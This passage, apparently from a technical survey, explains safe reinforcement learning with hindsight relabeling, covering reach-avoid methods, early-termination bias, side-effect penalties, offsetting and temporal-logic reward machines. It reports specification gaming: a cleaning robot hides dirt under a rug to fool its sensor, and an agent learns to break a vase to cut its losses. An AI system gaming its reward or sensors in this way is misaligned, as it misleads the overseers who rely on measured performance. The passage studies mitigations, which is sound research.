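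The relabeling rule checks only where an attempt ends, so RbSL can still relabel and copy an attempt that passed through the unsafe area. This matters less in these tasks because the obstacle is solid, and Cao and colleagues observe that violations tended to hinder the task. In the vase example, by contrast, causing damage saves time.

In *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*, Li and Zitnik (2025) tested a case closer to the vase example, since their simulated arm could move freely through the box it was supposed to avoid. Their method, RADT, relabels the forbidden region as well as the goal. It makes two copies of each random attempt, one with a box the attempt avoided and a success marker, the other with a box the attempt entered and a failure marker. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learns to predict the actions from the goal,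 the boxes and the marker. When the trained policy is used, the marker is always set to success.

The table shows how often the arm reached its goal and how much of the time it was inside the box, both in percent. AM-Lag is a value-learning method that penalizes cost with an adjustable λ.

| Method | Goals reached, box width 0.16 | Steps in box, width 0.16 | Goals reached, width 0.24 | Steps in box, width 0.24 |
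|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGCSL | 100 | 46 | 99 | 73 |
| RbSL | 99 | 36 | 100 | 70 |
| AM-Lag | 95 | 1 | 96 | 46 |
| RADT | 99 | 5 | 100 | 41 |

Every method reached at least 95 percent of its goals, so the success rate alone would reveal almost none of the difference in safety. RbSL did much worse here than its earlier results might suggest, perhaps because a box the arm can pass through doesn't prevent success. With the larger box, even the safest method spent 41 percent of its steps inside it. RADT had trained only on boxes up to 0.16 wide, while Li and Zitnik retrained the other methods for each width.

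They also applied RADT to a simulation of cell reprogramming, in which a series of genetic changes turns one type of cell into another. They identified the intermediate state the model visited most often, then told it to avoid that state. From one starting point, the model avoided the state completely by taking longer routes. From another, it visited the state less often. From a third, the state was unavoidable, but the model spent less time there. A cost limit of zero would have made the task impossible from the third starting point.

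### Failures that end an attempt

In some tasks, such as walking without falling, a failure ends the attempt. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) show in *Arrive and Survive* how relabeling can favour unsafe behaviour in such tasks. In contrastive reinforcement learning, which they study, the program draws relabeled goals only from states before the failure, then scales their total weight to 1, however few there are.

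If an attempt continues for L more steps before the robot falls, it keeps a share 1 − γ^L of its discounted future. With γ = 0.99, that share is 0.10 for 10 steps and 0.99 for 500. The standard method treats both shares as 1, so it overestimates the value of the short attempt about tenfold. Li and colleagues correct this mainly by estimating the share for each action and adding its logarithm to the action's score. The only extra information they need is whether the attempt ended in failure.

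Their method increased survival time in all 12 tasks they tested. In one task with a four-legged robot, average survival rose from 422 to 911 of 1,000 steps, and time at the goal rose from 277 to 684 steps, but the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal at least once fell from 87.2 to 81.0 percent. Across the 12 tasks, this share fell in five and rose in seven. In one task with a humanoid robot, it rose from 60.9 to 78.5 percent.

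These results are evidence that true relabeled examples can make an agent less safe, but the error comes from the way contrastive learning scales the goals. HER's value learning doesn't scale them this way. Li and colleagues also limit their method to failures that end an attempt, and breaking a vase doesn't end one.

If designers ended the attempt when the vase broke, an agent trained with HER's usual reward would learn to break the vase on purpose to stop losing points. If the vase breaks on the fifth step and the program adds no further rewards, the return is −4.8, better than the −9.1 for delivering the block. To prevent this, designers would have to add a large enough penalty when the vase breaks or reward success with positive numbers.

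### Costs for loopholes the designers know about

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested a cost as a remedy for a loophole built into the reward, without using relabeling. A robot on a 5 by 5 grid had to carry dirt from four cells to a bin. The reward depended on a sensor that counted cells without visible dirt, so the robot was rewarded as much for hiding dirt under a rug as for removing it. An agent trained on this reward covered two dirty cells and delivered nothing to the bin.

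Osei then charged the agent 2 points for each cell it covered and for any dirt it was still carrying at the end. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four units of dirt. In this environment, the total cost, counting 1 for each violation, exactly measures the gap between the sensor and the task:

gain on the sensor = units delivered + cost.

The equation holds because any dirt that disappears from view ends up delivered, covered or still in the robot's hands. With a hard limit of K on the cost, deliveries would therefore be at most K below the sensor gain. Osei's experiment used a fixed penalty instead of a hard limit.

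The trained agent's gain on the sensor was 3, from two deliveries less a cost of 1. Since it covered nothing, the cost must have come from dirt it picked up and never delivered, although Osei says the policy does not abandon dirt this way. The penalty was also not enough by itself. Half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the number of deliveries fell back towards that of the agent without the penalty.

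The guarantee also depends on the cost covering every way to fool the sensor. If the robot could push dirt off the grid, the equation would not hold until Osei added a cost for that too.

### General penalties for side effects

Some researchers have tried to penalize side effects without listing them, for example by penalizing the agent for making other states harder to reach. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines a state's reachability as the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps needed to reach the state. Once the vase is broken, every state with an intact vase has a reachability of 0. Dual goal representations use almost the same quantity, so an agent trained with full states as goals already learns much of what is needed to compute this penalty.

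A related method, attainable utility preservation, appeared in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets it out, the agent receives

r_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a₀)| / scale(s),

where Q_i is the value the agent could attain for auxiliary goal i, and a₀ is a baseline action, such as doing nothing. One choice for the scale is the sum of the attainable values after the baseline action.

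Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, keeping the vase intact and moving the block to the edge of the table, with attainable values of 1 and 0.8. Breaking the vase reduces the first value to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, so the penalty is λ × 1/1.8. If we ignore the discount on the penalty, λ must exceed about 5.7 for the penalty to outweigh the 3.2 points that the direct route saves.

The penalty doesn't depend on the desired goal, so it works with relabeling, although the program has to update stored penalties as its estimates of Q_i improve. But if the designers used FetchPush's own goals, which are all block positions, as the auxiliary goals, breaking the vase would leave nearly every value unchanged and the penalty would be close to zero.

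The baseline can also create bad incentives. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks, and is penalized for differences between the actual world and one in which it never acted. The vase breaks in that other world, so after collecting its reward, the robot can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this offsetting. A stepwise baseline avoids it by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing would leave it intact, so putting it back would incur a penalty.

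Attainable utility preservation penalizes increases in attainable value as well as decreases. This discourages the agent from gaining abilities it doesn't need, but also penalizes helpful changes, such as clearing a blocked path. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that summarizes this work, reports that the method scales to complex environments.

### Rules about the path

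Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about the path, such as "never cross the wet floor". "Always stay off the wet floor and eventually reach the kitchen" becomes

G ¬wet ∧ F kitchen,

where G means "at every step", F means "at some step", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

A program can track whether the robot has broken the rule by using a reward machine, a small set of memory states with conditions for moving between them. Here the memory needs a single bit u, which starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 if the robot steps on the wet floor. For a task with several stages, such as fetching a key before opening a door, the memory would record which stages the robot has completed.

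Adding this bit to the state makes relabeling possible again. The goal mapping returns the robot's location and u, and the success test requires both to match, so every attempt again succeeds at some goal. Suppose a robot starts in the hall, waits there for one step, then crosses the wet floor to the kitchen. The table gives the reward for each step under three goals.

| Location after the step | u | Kitchen, u = 0 | Kitchen, u = 1 | Hall, u = 0 |
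|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wet floor | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Relabeling turns the attempt into an example of reaching the kitchen by crossing the wet floor, but not of reaching it while staying dry. If every desired goal has u = 0, an agent with accurate value estimates takes a dry route whenever one exists. The policy and the value network both need u as an input because reaching the kitchen has no value once the robot has broken the rule.

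The program can also relabel the memory. When the robot crosses the wet floor and then walks from the kitchen to the pantry, the program can store a copy of the second walk with u = 0, provided the robot would have walked the same way with dry feet. Like the original form of HER, this works only if the label doesn't affect what happens next. A robot with wet feet might slip, and the copy would then be false.

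A rule can also be hard to write down, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) trains a model to judge whether a whole attempt is safe, and aims for 90 percent of attempts to comply. Its agent learned safe policies that performed well, while the standard algorithm SAC earned more reward but quickly settled on unsafe behaviour.

### What rewards cannot express

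Some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for several ways of defining a task, including as a set of acceptable policies.

A small example shows why. A robot passes through two rooms and can keep left or right in each. The designers accept either side as long as it is the same in both rooms. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards in the two rooms. The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to

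[r₁(left) + γr₂(left)] + [r₁(right) + γr₂(right)].

The returns of the two unacceptable policies, left then right and right then left, add up to the same total as the returns of the two acceptable ones, left both times and right both times, because both sums contain the same four rewards. The two acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones, whatever rewards the designers choose. Adding one bit of memory for the side the robot took in the first room solves the problem, because the reward in the second room can then depend on whether the sides match.

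Memory does not help with rules about how often something happens. Suppose a delivery robot should use two corridors equally often, so that neither gets crowded. The expected return of a policy that picks a corridor at random, with equal probability, is the average of the returns for always using one corridor and always using the other, so if the random policy is optimal, both of the others must be too. Cost limits can express this rule by allowing the robot to use each corridor on at most half of its trips. Relabeling can't produce examples of obeying it, because no single trip obeys or breaks the rule.
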